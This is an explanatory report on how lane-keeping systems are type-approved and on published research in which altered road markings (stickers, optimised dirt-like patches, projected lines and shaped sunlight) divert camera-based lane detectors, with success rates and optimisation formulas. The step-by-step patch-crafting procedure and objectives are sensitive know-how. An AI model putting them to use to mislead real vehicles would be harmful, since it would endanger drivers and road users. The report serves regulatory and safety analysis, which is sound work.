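# Altered and degraded road markings in the approval of vehicle lane-keeping systems

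## What do lane-keeping systems do, and who approves them?

A lane-keeping system warns the driver, corrects the steering or steers continuously so that a road vehicle stays in its lane. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites an adoption rate for lane keeping assist, the kind that acts on the steering, of 1.4 per cent among US vehicles of model year 2015 and 86.3 per cent among those of model year 2023. The argument for lane-keeping systems is that they prevent crashes. Vehicles leaving their lane account for roughly 37 per cent of US crashes, and studies of simple warning systems found 11 to 21 per cent fewer of the crashes they are meant to prevent, according to *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

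Nearly all these systems find the lane with a camera, so they depend on painted markings. Paint wears off, rain or snow can hide it, and new markings sometimes conflict with older ones after roadworks. Researchers have also shown that a person can make a car steer wrongly by altering the road surface. Understanding how the system produces a steering command helps show what an approval authority could check about either problem before a vehicle goes on sale.

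### From camera image to steering command

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design of a system that keeps a car centred in its lane. A front camera records an image, and software crops it to the relevant patch of road. A neural network, a program trained on many example images, then picks out points on the lane lines, and another routine typically fits smooth curves through them to estimate the lane's left and right edges. Many networks also use information from earlier images, since lane lines change little between images.

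*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) sorts the methods for this detection step into four families. The first classifies every pixel as line or background. The second chooses one pixel per image row for each line, the third starts from straight candidate lines and shifts them sideways, and the fourth computes the coefficients of a curve directly. All but the first have some assumption of a fairly straight lane, either built in or learned from training. This assumption helps the software bridge gaps in the paint, but it also means that the estimated lane is partly a guess.

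The software then turns the lane into a path, usually the line midway between the two edges. An error in the position of one edge therefore shifts the path by half as much. If the software places the left line half a metre too far to the right, the path shifts a quarter of a metre to the right. A control routine then calculates the steering angle that keeps the car as close to this path as its speed and physical limits allow.

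Finally, the steering motor carries out the command in small increments. The production system that Sato and colleagues tested limited steering changes to 0.25 degrees per control step, at 100 steps a second. A single false image could therefore turn the steering by at most 1.25 degrees before the next image arrived, even if the control routine had computed a 90-degree turn. At 45 mph (about 72 km/h), the car would move sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. A serious error requires the false lane to persist over many images, each taken from wherever the previous steering has put the car.

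Errors can occur at any of these stages, and Wang and colleagues found examples of each in recordings from production cars. Where another lane merged from the right, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 0.4 metres to the left and its lane keeping then switched off, although the lane detection was clear. A Ford Mach-E stayed central where the road divided, even though its lane detection was prone to trouble there. The researchers suspect that its planning software follows whichever line has not changed. On a sharp left-hand bend the Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 metres wide, probably because limits on steering torque or steering speed kept it from turning fast enough.

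A detection error does not translate directly into a steering error, so the quantity to watch is lateral deviation, the sideways distance between the vehicle's actual and intended path. Standard lane-detection benchmarks instead count a detected point as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true line, and they give a neighbouring lane's line the same weight as the car's own. Sato and Chen proposed measuring the largest gap between the car and the lane centre over a set period, with each steering change reflected in the next image. After comparing the two kinds of score, they concluded that some recent gains on the benchmarks may have made lane keeping worse.

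### Four functions with different drivers

The same camera and much of the same software can serve four functions, which differ in how long they steer and in who is responsible for the driving.

A lane departure warning system only alerts the driver that the vehicle is drifting out of its lane, so when it misses a line, the result is a missed warning. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which lists the safety equipment of new vehicles, requires buses and trucks to have one.

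The same law requires cars and vans to have an emergency lane-keeping system (ELKS). The system warns the driver and briefly corrects the vehicle's path when the vehicle leaves its lane, or is about to, and a collision may be imminent. The driver steers the rest of the time and can override the correction. A false line may cause the system to fail to correct a real drift, or to push against a driver who is steering properly.

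*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) defines a driver control assistance system (DCAS) as one that steers and controls speed continuously. The regulation was drawn up at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts international work on vehicle regulations. On the scale of the engineering body SAE, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), DCAS is Level 2, which means the car does part of the driving, and the driver must supervise and remains responsible throughout. The manufacturer declares the system boundaries, the limits within which the system is designed to assist. Because a wrongly detected lane directly affects the steering, safety depends heavily on controllability, a measure of how likely it is that harm can still be avoided once something has gone wrong. UNECE acknowledges that drivers tend to supervise such a system less closely the better it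 works.

An automated driving system (ADS, SAE Levels 3 to 5) performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. The driver may stop paying attention only when using such a system. EU law separates automated vehicles, in which a driver may still have to step in, from fully automated ones, which need no supervision. An ADS might mistake a stain for a lane line when nobody is watching the road, so the system itself has to cope with the mistake.

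These functions overlap. A car with DCAS must also have a lane departure warning or prevention system. While active, DCAS may suppress emergency steering functions if the rules on those functions allow it. Some continuous steering functions are approved under an older steering rule, UN Regulation No 79, and fall outside Regulation No 171 unless the manufacturer declares them part of a DCAS.

### Type approval

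In Europe and many other places, a vehicle with a lane-keeping system needs type approval, official certification that the vehicle type meets set requirements, before the manufacturer can sell it. The international basis is a 1958 agreement under which countries adopt common technical regulations and recognise each other's approvals (current text in United Nations, 2016). Within the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (European Union, 2018) sets out the procedure, and approvals under the UN regulations listed in EU law count as EU approvals.

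The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one country, submitting a documentation package and a vehicle that represents the type. The authority decides whether to approve the type, but it may leave the testing to a technical service, which is a laboratory or inspection body it has designated. If the type passes, the authority issues a certificate. From then on, the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle it builds matches the approved type, though not every vehicle is tested.

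The evidence for approval comes mainly from track tests and safety audits. In a track test, the technical service drives the vehicle through a situation described in a regulation, with known markings and speeds, and compares the result with a limit. In a safety audit, the authority reviews the manufacturer's documents and processes. This review covers what the system does, what its limits are, which hazards the engineers considered and how they checked their work. Some of the more sensitive analysis stays at the manufacturer's premises, where the authority can inspect it.

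Audits are needed because track tests can cover only a few dozen of the countless situations that arise on the road. In Regulation No 171, UNECE acknowledges that performance tests cannot fully verify some requirements, so assessors have to study the design. But an audit of a particular hazard may involve no driving. The authority checks whether the manufacturer's explanation is understandable and logical and whether the manufacturer has completed its validation plans. It may also run or order tests to verify the safety concept. When it tests declared functions, it follows the manufacturer's procedures unless the regulation prescribes one. Regulation No 171 adds tests on public roads and monitoring by the manufacturer after sale, but monitoring can reveal a problem only once customers are driving the cars.

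Under mutual recognition, once one country's authority grants an approval under a UN regulation, every other country that applies the regulation must accept it without requiring further tests or documents. Approvals from Britain's authority can also be used towards EU approvals of whole vehicles, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *UNECE Type Approval*. A country that finds vehicles departing from the approved type or from the regulation can complain to the authority that issued the approval, and if the problem concerns technical requirements, it may ban sales until the fault is fixed. But if the common procedure contains no misleading road marking, a second authority cannot add a track test with one as a condition of recognising the approval.

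In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles comply, and no authority checks them before sale. This self-certification is incompatible with the 1958 Agreement, according to *Harmonization of conditions for approval* by the VDA, the German car industry association, so the country remains outside it.

Novel systems can take longer to approve in Europe, and one such process was under way in December 2026. In April, the Dutch authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving Supervised, which despite its name is a driver assistance system, after 18 months of tests, according to CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*. RDW analysed data from vehicles driven in Europe and also collected its own, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. According to the *Q&A* (2026) of the European Transport Safety Council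 (ETSC), a road-safety group, other member states may adopt such an approval individually, but it becomes valid across the EU only if a majority in a committee of member states supports it, and the committee may vote on 15 December.

### Altered markings and degraded markings

A degraded marking is a genuine marking that is worn, wet, covered, missing or in conflict with another, without anyone intending to mislead. A deliberate alteration is a physical change to the road or its appearance made to mislead a vehicle. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) describes a typical attacker, who never touches the car. They know how its system works, can drive the same model to collect data, and place something on the road that looks harmless to human drivers but diverts the car from its path.

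A camera image doesn't show whether a road crew forgot to remove an old line or a vandal painted an identical one. A test with conflicting lines would therefore also cover some crude alterations. The distinction between accidental and deliberate markings still matters for estimating risk. Let q(s) be the chance that a car leaves its lane in road scene s, and p(s) the share of driving in which that scene occurs. The risk from degraded markings is the sum of p(s) × q(s) over all scenes. Degraded markings occur with a natural frequency, so researchers can estimate this risk by driving. Yang and colleagues used 39,800 seconds of ordinary driving in 13 production models and sorted the markings into clear, low-contrast, faded and occluded.

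An attacker chooses the scene, so p(s) no longer matters. The relevant quantity is the largest q(s) among the alterations the attacker can make without arousing suspicion. Sato and colleagues used a computer to search for such an alteration. They repeatedly adjusted the pattern of a dirty-looking road patch, simulating how the car would move and what its camera would record next, to find one that would push the car out of its lane before an average driver could react. Ordinary dirt is very unlikely to form such a pattern by chance, so a survey of worn roads would almost certainly miss it.

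A good result on typical faded lines is therefore useful evidence about everyday risk but weak evidence about an attack. If the test procedure fixes a marking in advance, even a severe one, a pass shows only that the car can handle that marking, and an attacker who reads the published procedure can try another. However, finding a marking that misleads the car takes knowledge of the system, recordings of the chosen road and access to its surface, which few people will have or bother to obtain, whereas every driver encounters worn paint. An authority with limited track time could reasonably put worn paint first. It would still need other evidence about alterations, which at present could come from a test or a documentation file.

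The main question is therefore whether any rule requires a technical service to drive a vehicle over misleading markings before its type goes on sale, or whether the manufacturer only has to document how the system would handle them.

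## How can paint, patches or shadows on the road mislead the system?

Requiring a track test with misleading markings makes sense only if such markings can divert real cars. Since 2019 researchers have tried four kinds of alteration: false lines stuck to the road, patches with a calculated pattern of dirt, lines projected as light, and sunlight shaped to resemble paint. All four target the lane-detection step, and each has diverted at least one system. But few experiments combined a real alteration, a moving car and the car's own steering software, and the highest success rates come from experiments that lacked at least one of these.

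### False lines

In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues worked with the Keen Security Lab of the Chinese internet company Tencent to make a Tesla follow a lane line that did not exist. They used a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. Tesla has replaced that software many times since, so the result shows a type of weakness rather than how current Teslas behave.

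A lane detector must be sensitive enough to pick up faint and worn paint, but this one was so sensitive that it detected a small, inconspicuous marking as a strong lane line. The researchers proposed rejecting lines much smaller than real lane lines, which suggests that the Tesla software had no effective check on line size.

The researchers describe their attacker as having no prior knowledge of the detection software, but their work required considerable access. They bought no special information from Tesla, but they reverse-engineered the car's software until they could read from its graphics processor both the camera image that entered lane detection and the image of detected lines that came out. This let them add a marking to the camera image digitally and see the resulting line at once, without sticking anything to a road. They described each digital marking by physical quantities such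 as length, position and brightness so that they could reproduce it on the ground.

The search for a good marking used a simple score:

S = V(lane) / V(marking)

V(lane) is the total brightness of the false line in the output image, where brighter pixels indicate higher confidence. V(marking) is the brightness the marking adds to the input image, summed over the pixels it covers. A high S therefore means a hard-to-see marking produces a line that the software detects clearly. If no false line appears, S is zero. The researchers compared five search methods, all of which needed only the network's inputs and outputs. The best was particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate markings change step by step, each moving partly towards the best ones found so far.

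Jing and colleagues then put stickers on the ground, and the car's detector registered them as a lane line in both bright and dark surroundings. The stickers had to be visible to the camera, so a driver could see them too. The researchers acknowledge that an attentive driver who knew of the attack might notice them, but argue that most drivers would ignore such small marks, especially when the car is steering itself.

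In the driving test, the Tesla approached a crossroads, where the real lines stop, at a little over 40 km/h. It followed the false line and ended up 5.1 metres to the side, in the oncoming lane. The researchers put the swerve at 0.918 seconds, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds a driver needs to react to something unexpected. The test was a filmed demonstration, and they give no success rate for repeated runs.

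That figure was calculated from the car's speed, and it is too short for a car that is initially travelling straight ahead. To move a distance y sideways in a time t, such a car needs a sideways acceleration of about 2y/t². Here that is 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. At 3 m/s², already a firm turn, the same movement would take about 1.8 seconds, although the car would enter the wrong lane before then. The test shows that a false line can send a car into oncoming traffic, but not that the driver had no time to intervene.

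Tesla confirmed that the markings could change the car's behaviour, stressed that drivers must pay full attention while automatic steering is on, and mentioned no plan for a fix. A manufacturer of a Level 2 system could give a similar answer in an approval document, because the driver remains responsible.

### Patches that look like dirt

Sato and colleagues objected that the Tesla experiment took place where there were no lane lines, outside the conditions for which lane centring is designed. They wanted to divert a car on a normally marked road without adding anything that resembles a line. Their patch looks like a dirty road repair. It leaves the real lane lines visible, and its grey spots are always darker than those lines.

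The patch exploits a general weakness of neural networks. Someone who can calculate how each part of the input affects the output can find a pattern that looks harmless to people but changes the output greatly. Researchers call an input with such a pattern an adversarial example. Here the pattern bends the lane edges that the network estimates, even though the real lines are still in the image. The attacker needs a recording of the chosen road and the complete detection software, because the calculation runs backwards through the network.

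The difficulty is that the images depend on one another. Since the steering limits make a single false image almost harmless, the pattern has to work over a whole sequence, and a pattern designed for a car in the middle of the lane may stop working once the car has begun to drift. The search takes thousands of rounds, too many for driving a real car over each version of the patch, so the researchers simulated the drive:

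1. They took a recording of one normal drive along the road and converted its images into views from above.
2. They inserted the current version of the patch at the same place on the road in every image.
3. They converted the first image back into the driver's view and ran the lane-keeping software on it to obtain a steering angle.
4. A simple model of the car's motion calculated where that angle would take the car by the next image.
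5. They shifted and rotated the next recorded image to match this new position, ran the software again, and continued to the end of the sequence.
6. They calculated how each part of the patch should change to divert the car further, averaged the answer over all the images, altered the patch accordingly and began again.

Step 6 needs a quantity to push up or down. The obvious choice is the steering angle, but the control routine that computes it does not allow the necessary calculation of gradients, meaning how much the result changes when each input changes slightly. Sato and colleagues used the planned path instead, since the control routine tries to follow it. Their objective has two parts:

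F = Σ ρ′(t, d) + λ × Σ ‖Ω(t)‖

The software calculates a planned path, the curve ρ, from image t and those before it. The slope of this curve at point d ahead of the car is ρ′(t, d), and the first sum runs over all images and points. A path straight ahead has a slope of zero, so a large sum means a path that bends to one side throughout the sequence. Ω(t) is the part of image t that the patch occupies, and ‖Ω(t)‖ measures how strong the pattern is there. λ sets how heavily the search penalises a conspicuous pattern. The search therefore bends the path as far as it can while keeping the dirt faint.

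Sato and colleagues tested the patch on OpenPilot, open-source driver assistance software that owners can add to more than 80 car models by mounting a camera device. They used the detection model from version 0.7.0, released in December 2019. From recordings of a Toyota RAV4 in California, they chose 40 ten-second clips, half from highways and half from local roads, and tried to divert the car both left and right in each. An attempt succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of driver reaction time. Between 97.5 and 100 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on how faint the pattern was, and the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), a short early version of the study, had reported 0.9 to 1.3 seconds in three highway scenes.

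Two simpler attacks succeeded less often on the same recordings. One optimised the pattern for a single image, allowing for small changes of position and angle but not for the car's response. It succeeded in 50 per cent of cases with the longest patch and in none with the shortest, compared with 100 per cent and 66 per cent for the full method. The other drew a solid white line across the same area, and Sato and colleagues chose the best end points by trying every combination on a fixed grid. Its success rate ranged from 2.5 per cent to 54 per cent. A plain false line often fails to mislead the system on a road with good markings, so a car that passes a test with one may still follow a calculated pattern.

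*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) nevertheless treats drawn lines as the more severe vulnerability, because they are much easier to put on a road. To use a patch, an attacker needs the target's software and has to do considerable work on site. Sato and colleagues found, however, that a patch made for one of three OpenPilot detection models also worked on another 63 per cent of the time on average. A software update would therefore weaken an existing patch, but might not make it harmless.

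All these percentages come from real recordings with a digitally inserted patch and a calculated path. To check whether a printed patch would still work when filmed, the team built a road at a scale of 1:12 and filmed it with OpenPilot's own device. The software output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left with the patch, close to the predicted 23.4 degrees, and 0.9 degrees to the right without it. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions, from sunset to an overcast midday. Because the camera stood still on a tripod, the experiment tested the printing and the optics but not how the system performs while driving.

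The next test used a moving car in a driving simulator. With OpenPilot 0.6.6 in control, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, with ten runs from each of 18 starting positions.

Sato, Shen and colleagues ran the real-vehicle test in a 2021 follow-up, *WIP* (short for "work in progress"). They installed OpenPilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove at about 45 km/h along a little-used dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They fed the false lane positions from their simulation directly into the software, after the detection step, and put no patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false data and in none of the ten runs without it.

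The Camry's other safety functions did little to help. Lane departure warning did not trigger because it relied on the same false lane as the steering. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never engaged, which the researchers attribute to cautious settings that avoid false alarms. The cardboard obstacle may also have contributed, since cardboard reflects radar poorly. The test shows what happens once OpenPilot detects a false lane, but not whether a real patch would cause this on a real road, which Sato and colleagues name as a limitation. They had no access to a private track, and OpenPilot would not engage on the Camry below 45 km/h.

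The follow-up also tested whether people would take over when they saw the patch. A hundred people, 79 of whom had used a lane-centring system, looked at still images of the road ahead on a screen. At 2.5 seconds before the lane departure, fewer than 15 per cent would have taken over for the two fainter patterns, about the same as for a clean repair patch. Just before the patch took effect, fewer than 25 per cent would have done so for the most visible pattern. The researchers had excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road.

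### The expected road centre

OpenPilot's detector fits curves to the lane lines, but other families of detector produce different kinds of output. To attack all four families on equal terms, Sato and Chen needed an objective that made sense for each. They chose the "expected road centre", the average sideways position of all detected lines, weighted by each line's probability. If the lines lie evenly on either side of the image, this average falls in the middle.

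For detectors that classify every pixel, or choose one pixel per row, the formula is:

C = 1/(L × H) × Σ i × P(l, i, j)

C is the expected road centre. The network produces L probability maps, each a grid of W columns and H rows laid over the image. P(l, i, j) is the probability that a lane line passes through the cell in map l, column i (counted from the left) and row j. Multiplying each column number by its probability and adding along a row gives the line's average position in that row. Adding these positions over all rows and maps and dividing by L × H gives their average, C. If i is a fraction of the image width, C = 0.5 is the centre of the image.

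If a detector finds the left line at 0.3 and the right line at 0.7, C is 0.5. If a patch makes the left line appear at 0.4, C rises to 0.55 and the planned path moves to the right. The search maximizes C to divert the car to the right and minimizes it to divert the car to the left.

A detector that outputs a curve for each line has no probability map, so the formula uses the curve:

C = 1/(L × n) × Σ [jᵈ, jᵈ⁻¹, …, j, 1] · p(l)

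Here L is the number of detected lines, and n is the number of heights in the image at which the formula samples them. The letter j now stands for one of these heights. The list p(l) holds the coefficients of line l, and d is the degree of the curve, which was 3 in the detector that Sato and Chen used. Multiplying each power of j by its coefficient and adding up the products gives the line's sideways position at that height. The formula sums over all lines and heights.

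Detectors of the remaining family start from a large set of straight candidate lines, or anchors, and shift them sideways:

C = Σ π(l) × [1/m(l) × Σ (a(l, j) + δ(l, j))]

Candidate l has position a(l, j) at height j, to which the network adds a shift δ(l, j). The inner sum runs over the m(l) heights at which the candidate has a position, so the expression in square brackets is the candidate's average sideways position. The outer sum runs over all candidates, each weighted by π(l), the probability that it is a real lane line.

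Sato and Chen replaced the slopes in the patch procedure with this objective. The formula is a convenient target for a search, but a poor measure of danger. It is an exact average only if the probabilities add up to one, along each row of a map or across all the candidates. A pixel-by-pixel detector doesn't guarantee this, so C can also change because the network has become more or less confident. C also counts the lines of neighbouring lanes as heavily as the car's own, so a pattern could raise C by displacing a line two lanes away without affecting the steering. Sato and Chen therefore judged the results by lateral deviation. The four families did not all respond to the patches in the same way.

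### Projected lines

A projector can put a line on the road without anyone touching the surface. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues define a phantom as an image without depth that such a system mistakes for a real object. They tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver but does not steer. Most of their phantoms were false pedestrians, cars and traffic signs. A projected person made the Model X slow from 18 to 14 mph (about 29 to 23 km/h).

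In the same series of experiments, the researchers projected lane lines. The Model X, with hardware 2.5, followed them across the yellow centre line towards the oncoming lane, according to the news site Security Affairs. Like the Tencent test, this was a demonstration on a real car, with hardware of the same generation.

This attack also exploits the detection step, but the attacker needs no knowledge of the software. Nassi and colleagues stress that their method requires no special expertise, costs a few hundred dollars and leaves no evidence. The projector can be mounted on a drone, so the attacker need not approach the road. The researchers believe that the Tesla reacted to false obstacles because its designers preferred a needless reaction to a missed danger, even when radar and ultrasonic sensors detected nothing.

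Those sensors would not help with lane lines. Radar could reveal that a projected pedestrian has no body, but a painted line is as flat as a projected one. To tell the two lines apart, the system has to rely on the camera, for example by analysing the reflected light, or on independent knowledge of where the lane runs.

Projection is the easiest of the four alterations for a driver to spot. Jing and colleagues point out that it works only in the dark and is easy to notice. Ben-Gurion University's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reports that most of the projected images would not fool a typical human driver. But the driver may not be watching, since people tend to supervise a system less closely when it works well.

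### Shaped sunlight

The fourth method needs no projector. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, since revised and extended) describes a canopy or panel with openings that stands beside the road. It shades part of the road, and sunlight through the openings leaves bright strips within the shade. The researchers call these strips negative shadows.

They attribute the effect to how software handles shadows. The brightness of a point in an image is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by how much the surface reflects. Shade reduces the light but doesn't change the surface, so many programs estimate the reduction and correct for it before they look for lane lines. A perfect correction would make the shaded road look as bright as the sunlit strip, but an imperfect one leaves a difference. If the shade cuts the light to 40 per cent and the software restores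 it to only 70 per cent, the strip remains about 1.4 times as bright as the road around it, with straight edges like those of paint. A detector that relies heavily on contrast might make the same mistake without a correction step.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's software. The researchers searched for strips that three publicly available detectors, CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet, would all mark as lane lines. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the better half of a set of candidates, then combines and slightly changes them. Half of each candidate's score measured how much of the strip the detectors marked as a line, and the other half measured how many detectors it fooled. They then tested the resulting kind of strip on OpenPilot, which they had not used in the search.

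OpenPilot 0.9.5, released in 2023, was connected to a driving simulator and tested in three situations: a left turn, a road with oncoming traffic and a road with a shoulder. The car left its lane only when the light formed both edges of a false lane. With a single false line, the system briefly treated it as real, then returned to the real markings or the kerb. The success rate depended on speed and on the length of the strips, and at the greatest length it averaged 93 per cent across the three situations. In some combinations of speed and length the car never left its lane. The tests give no single time to lane departure to compare with the 0.9 seconds for the patch.

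The researchers moved OpenPilot's camera device along a model road in the laboratory and varied the brightness of the strips. The software mistook a strip for a lane line sooner when the strips were brighter. It first did so after 64 centimetres at about 40 lux, a dim indoor level, and after 10 centimetres at about 760 lux.

There was also one outdoor trial with a real car, a 2022 Honda Civic steered by OpenPilot 0.9.5, in sunlight on private ground. The software took first one strip and then the other as lane edges, and the car ran into cardboard barriers. This is the most complete test of any of the four methods on relatively recent software, but the course was unusual. The real lane was only 20 metres long and 1.6 metres wide, which is narrower than the car and less than half the width of a standard American highway lane. Genuine lines so close together may have been easier to displace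 than those of a normal lane, so the trial shows that the mechanism works in sunlight but not how it would perform on a public road.

Drivers would probably not notice anything suspicious. In a study with simulated videos, 80 per cent of participants missed the strips on a clear day and 85 per cent missed them on a wet road. The clear-day figure is close to the 86 per cent who reported nothing unusual in a clear-day video without strips. However, the simulated car moved at only 8 to 10 km/h, and the participants were watching rather than driving. Unlike the other methods, this one works only when the sun, the building and the road are suitably aligned.

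The four methods make different demands on the attacker, and researchers have taken them to different stages:

| Alteration | What the attacker needs to know | Closest test to a real attack | Result of that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False lines | Inputs and outputs of the detector | Stickers on the road, Tesla Model S, software 2018.6.1 | Car entered the oncoming lane |
| Dirt-like patch | Complete detection software and a recording of the road | False lane data fed into OpenPilot on a Toyota Camry, no patch | Collision in 10 of 10 runs |
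| Projected lines | Nothing about the software | Projection on the road, Tesla Model X, hardware 2.5 | Car crossed the centre line |
| Shaped sunlight | Nothing about the victim's software | Sunlight on a private course, Honda Civic with OpenPilot 0.9.5 | Car hit cardboard barriers |

These experiments do not give authorities the probability that a real alteration would divert a real car at normal speed. The rates reported over many runs come from tests that simulated the alteration or the drive, while the tests with a real alteration and a real car were demonstrations.

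### Work on newer systems

Much of the research in 2025 and 2026 has shifted from lane lines to newer kinds of driving software. Some vehicles now use their cameras to build a small map of lanes, kerbs and crossings as they drive, which is called online map construction. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows that subtle interference at the roadside can disrupt this process without altering the road surface.

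*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) uses an image-generating model to search for ordinary-looking shadows and road textures, rather than planted objects, that spoil the vehicle's map at a chosen place. If such conditions can arise naturally, an attacker might only have to find them or wait for them. It would then be hard to tell from the road itself whether a marking was deliberately altered or had degraded. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, show that natural shadows and similar effects can lead OpenPilot to make wrong decisions in simulation.

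Other new systems use a single network, called an end-to-end planner, to turn camera images into a path without a separate lane-detection step. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested optimised patches against four such planners on recorded drives. On one drive, the patch succeeded against all four, while a patch with a random texture caused no consistent harm. This again suggests that the effect depends on optimising the pattern, not just on adding clutter. Over the full set of drives, one planner's driving score fell by at most 3.3 per cent.

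The patches caused frontal collisions, but the car never left the road or entered the wrong lane. The patches were designed to cause collisions, so this doesn't show that end-to-end planners can't be steered out of their lane. But a test that records only lane departures could miss the harm an altered scene does to this type of system. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes a related method, in which a distorted picture painted on the road looks like a solid object from the approaching car's viewpoint, so the camera registers an obstacle where there is only paint.

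Fooling one component is also weak evidence that an attack would affect the whole car. Citing earlier work, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) warns that an attack causing more than 70 per cent misdetection can still have no effect on the complete driving system, and calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware. However, nobody appears to have published a road test of deliberately false markings on the current software of a factory-fitted lane-keeping system. The published road tests of factory systems used Tesla hardware that is now several generations old.

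### Alterations outside research

There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone altering lane markings to mislead a car, other than for research. The most direct statement on the subject is in the abstract of the phantom study, carried by the International Association for Cryptologic Research in January 2020, which states that attacks of this kind had not yet occurred in the wild (IACR, 2020). In the nearly seven years since then, the number of cars that steer by lane lines has grown greatly.

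That abstract explains this by the risk of discovery, which outweighed the benefit of most attacks because they required someone to go to the scene, handle equipment there and leave traces. It argues that projection changes this balance because the attacker can stay at a distance and leaves nothing on the road. The same is partly true of shaped sunlight, although it requires a physical canopy, whose owner may be easy to identify.

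We can therefore infer less from the lack of reports about projected lines than from the lack of reports about stickers or patches. A crash investigator who arrived the next day could find a sticker but would find no trace of a projection. If the car had been using a Level 2 system, investigators might simply conclude that the driver had failed to supervise it. Even a sticker could be mistaken for a remnant of roadworks unless someone examined what the car's software had detected at that spot.

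It is also unclear who would want to do this. The short early version of the patch study suggests that a company might try to damage a competitor's reputation, and that terrorists might have political or financial motives, but gives no example of either. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could put an obstacle on the road, which would endanger every passing car and require no knowledge of the cars' software. An advantage of altering a marking instead is that the crash may look like an ordinary failure of the car or its driver.

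## Does a misled camera mean that the car leaves its lane?

A false lane in the detector's output makes the car leave its lane only if the error lasts for many images, passes through the planning software and steers the car over the line within the steering limits before the driver intervenes. Each of these stages stops some errors, but how well they stop a deliberate alteration depends largely on whether the person who made it took them into account.

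### After the detector

The clearest measurements of the difference between fooling a detector and making the car drive wrongly concern stop signs. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, reproduced five published attacks that use printed patterns to make a detector overlook a stop sign. They filmed the altered signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres and recorded how often each detector found the sign at each distance. Then they fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software. Judged by the detector alone, the attacks succeeded 5 to 71 per cent of the time, but the simulated car never overran the stop line in runs at 25, 30 or 35 mph (about 40, 48 and 56 km/h).

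A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90 per cent of images taken between 15 and 20 metres away, before the car had to brake. The tracking software keeps an object on its list when the detector loses it for a few images, and in every case it had listed the sign in time. The researchers then redesigned the attack around the car's braking distance and the size of the sign in the image, and violations rose by around 70 per cent. The software that processes the detector's output therefore gives good protection against attacks designed without considering it, but much less against attacks that take it into account.

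Attacking lane keeping has some advantages over hiding a stop sign. To hide a sign, the attacker has to overcome the tracker's memory, but a false lane stays in view as the car approaches, so that memory may come to hold the false lane. The car also corrects its steering continuously instead of making a single decision, so a small error in each image adds up.

OpenPilot's network outputs a left line, a right line and a predicted path, an estimate of where the car should go based partly on earlier images. The planner averages the three, giving more weight to whatever the network is more confident about. According to *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, confidence in the lines drops sharply as the car nears a dirt-like patch, so the predicted path gains weight. This fallback would help on a road with worn paint, but the same network produces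 the predicted path from the same images, and the patch eventually bends the path too.

The steering limits mainly buy time. They also slow the car's return once the detector finds the real lane again.

The car's movement can weaken an attack optimised for a single camera image. In *Highway Hijackers*, Blazevic, Toch and Basic tested such a patch against four detectors in a driving simulator. When they inserted the patch into the camera stream at a fixed place in the image, 95 to 100 per cent of attacks succeeded. When they placed it in the simulated road, where its size and angle change as the car approaches, the success rates for three detectors fell to 21, 48 and 67 per cent, while the fourth stayed at 98 per cent. The rates would probably have fallen less with a patch optimised over a whole sequence of images.

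### Four detectors under the same attacks

In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen tested whether the type of detector makes a difference. They connected one research model from each of the four families to OpenPilot's steering control. They tried to divert the car both left and right in each of 20 recordings of highway driving, for 40 cases per attack. An attack succeeded if, within 2.5 seconds, the car strayed more than 0.735 metres in the intended direction from the path it took without the attack. On a highway lane 3.6 metres wide, that deviation brings the car's side to the line.

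They used three attacks: the calculated dirt-like patch, made with full access to the detector; a similar patch, made only by querying the detector and observing its outputs; and a plain white line whose start, end and width a search program chose.

| Detector | How it finds lines | Strayed without any attack | Patch, full access | Patch, queries only | Drawn white line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
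| LaneATT | Shifts straight candidate lines sideways | 20% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| UltraFast | Chooses one pixel per image row | 25% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| SCNN | Classifies every pixel | 30% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| PolyLaneNet | Computes the coefficients of a curve | 5% | 48% | 25% | 30% |

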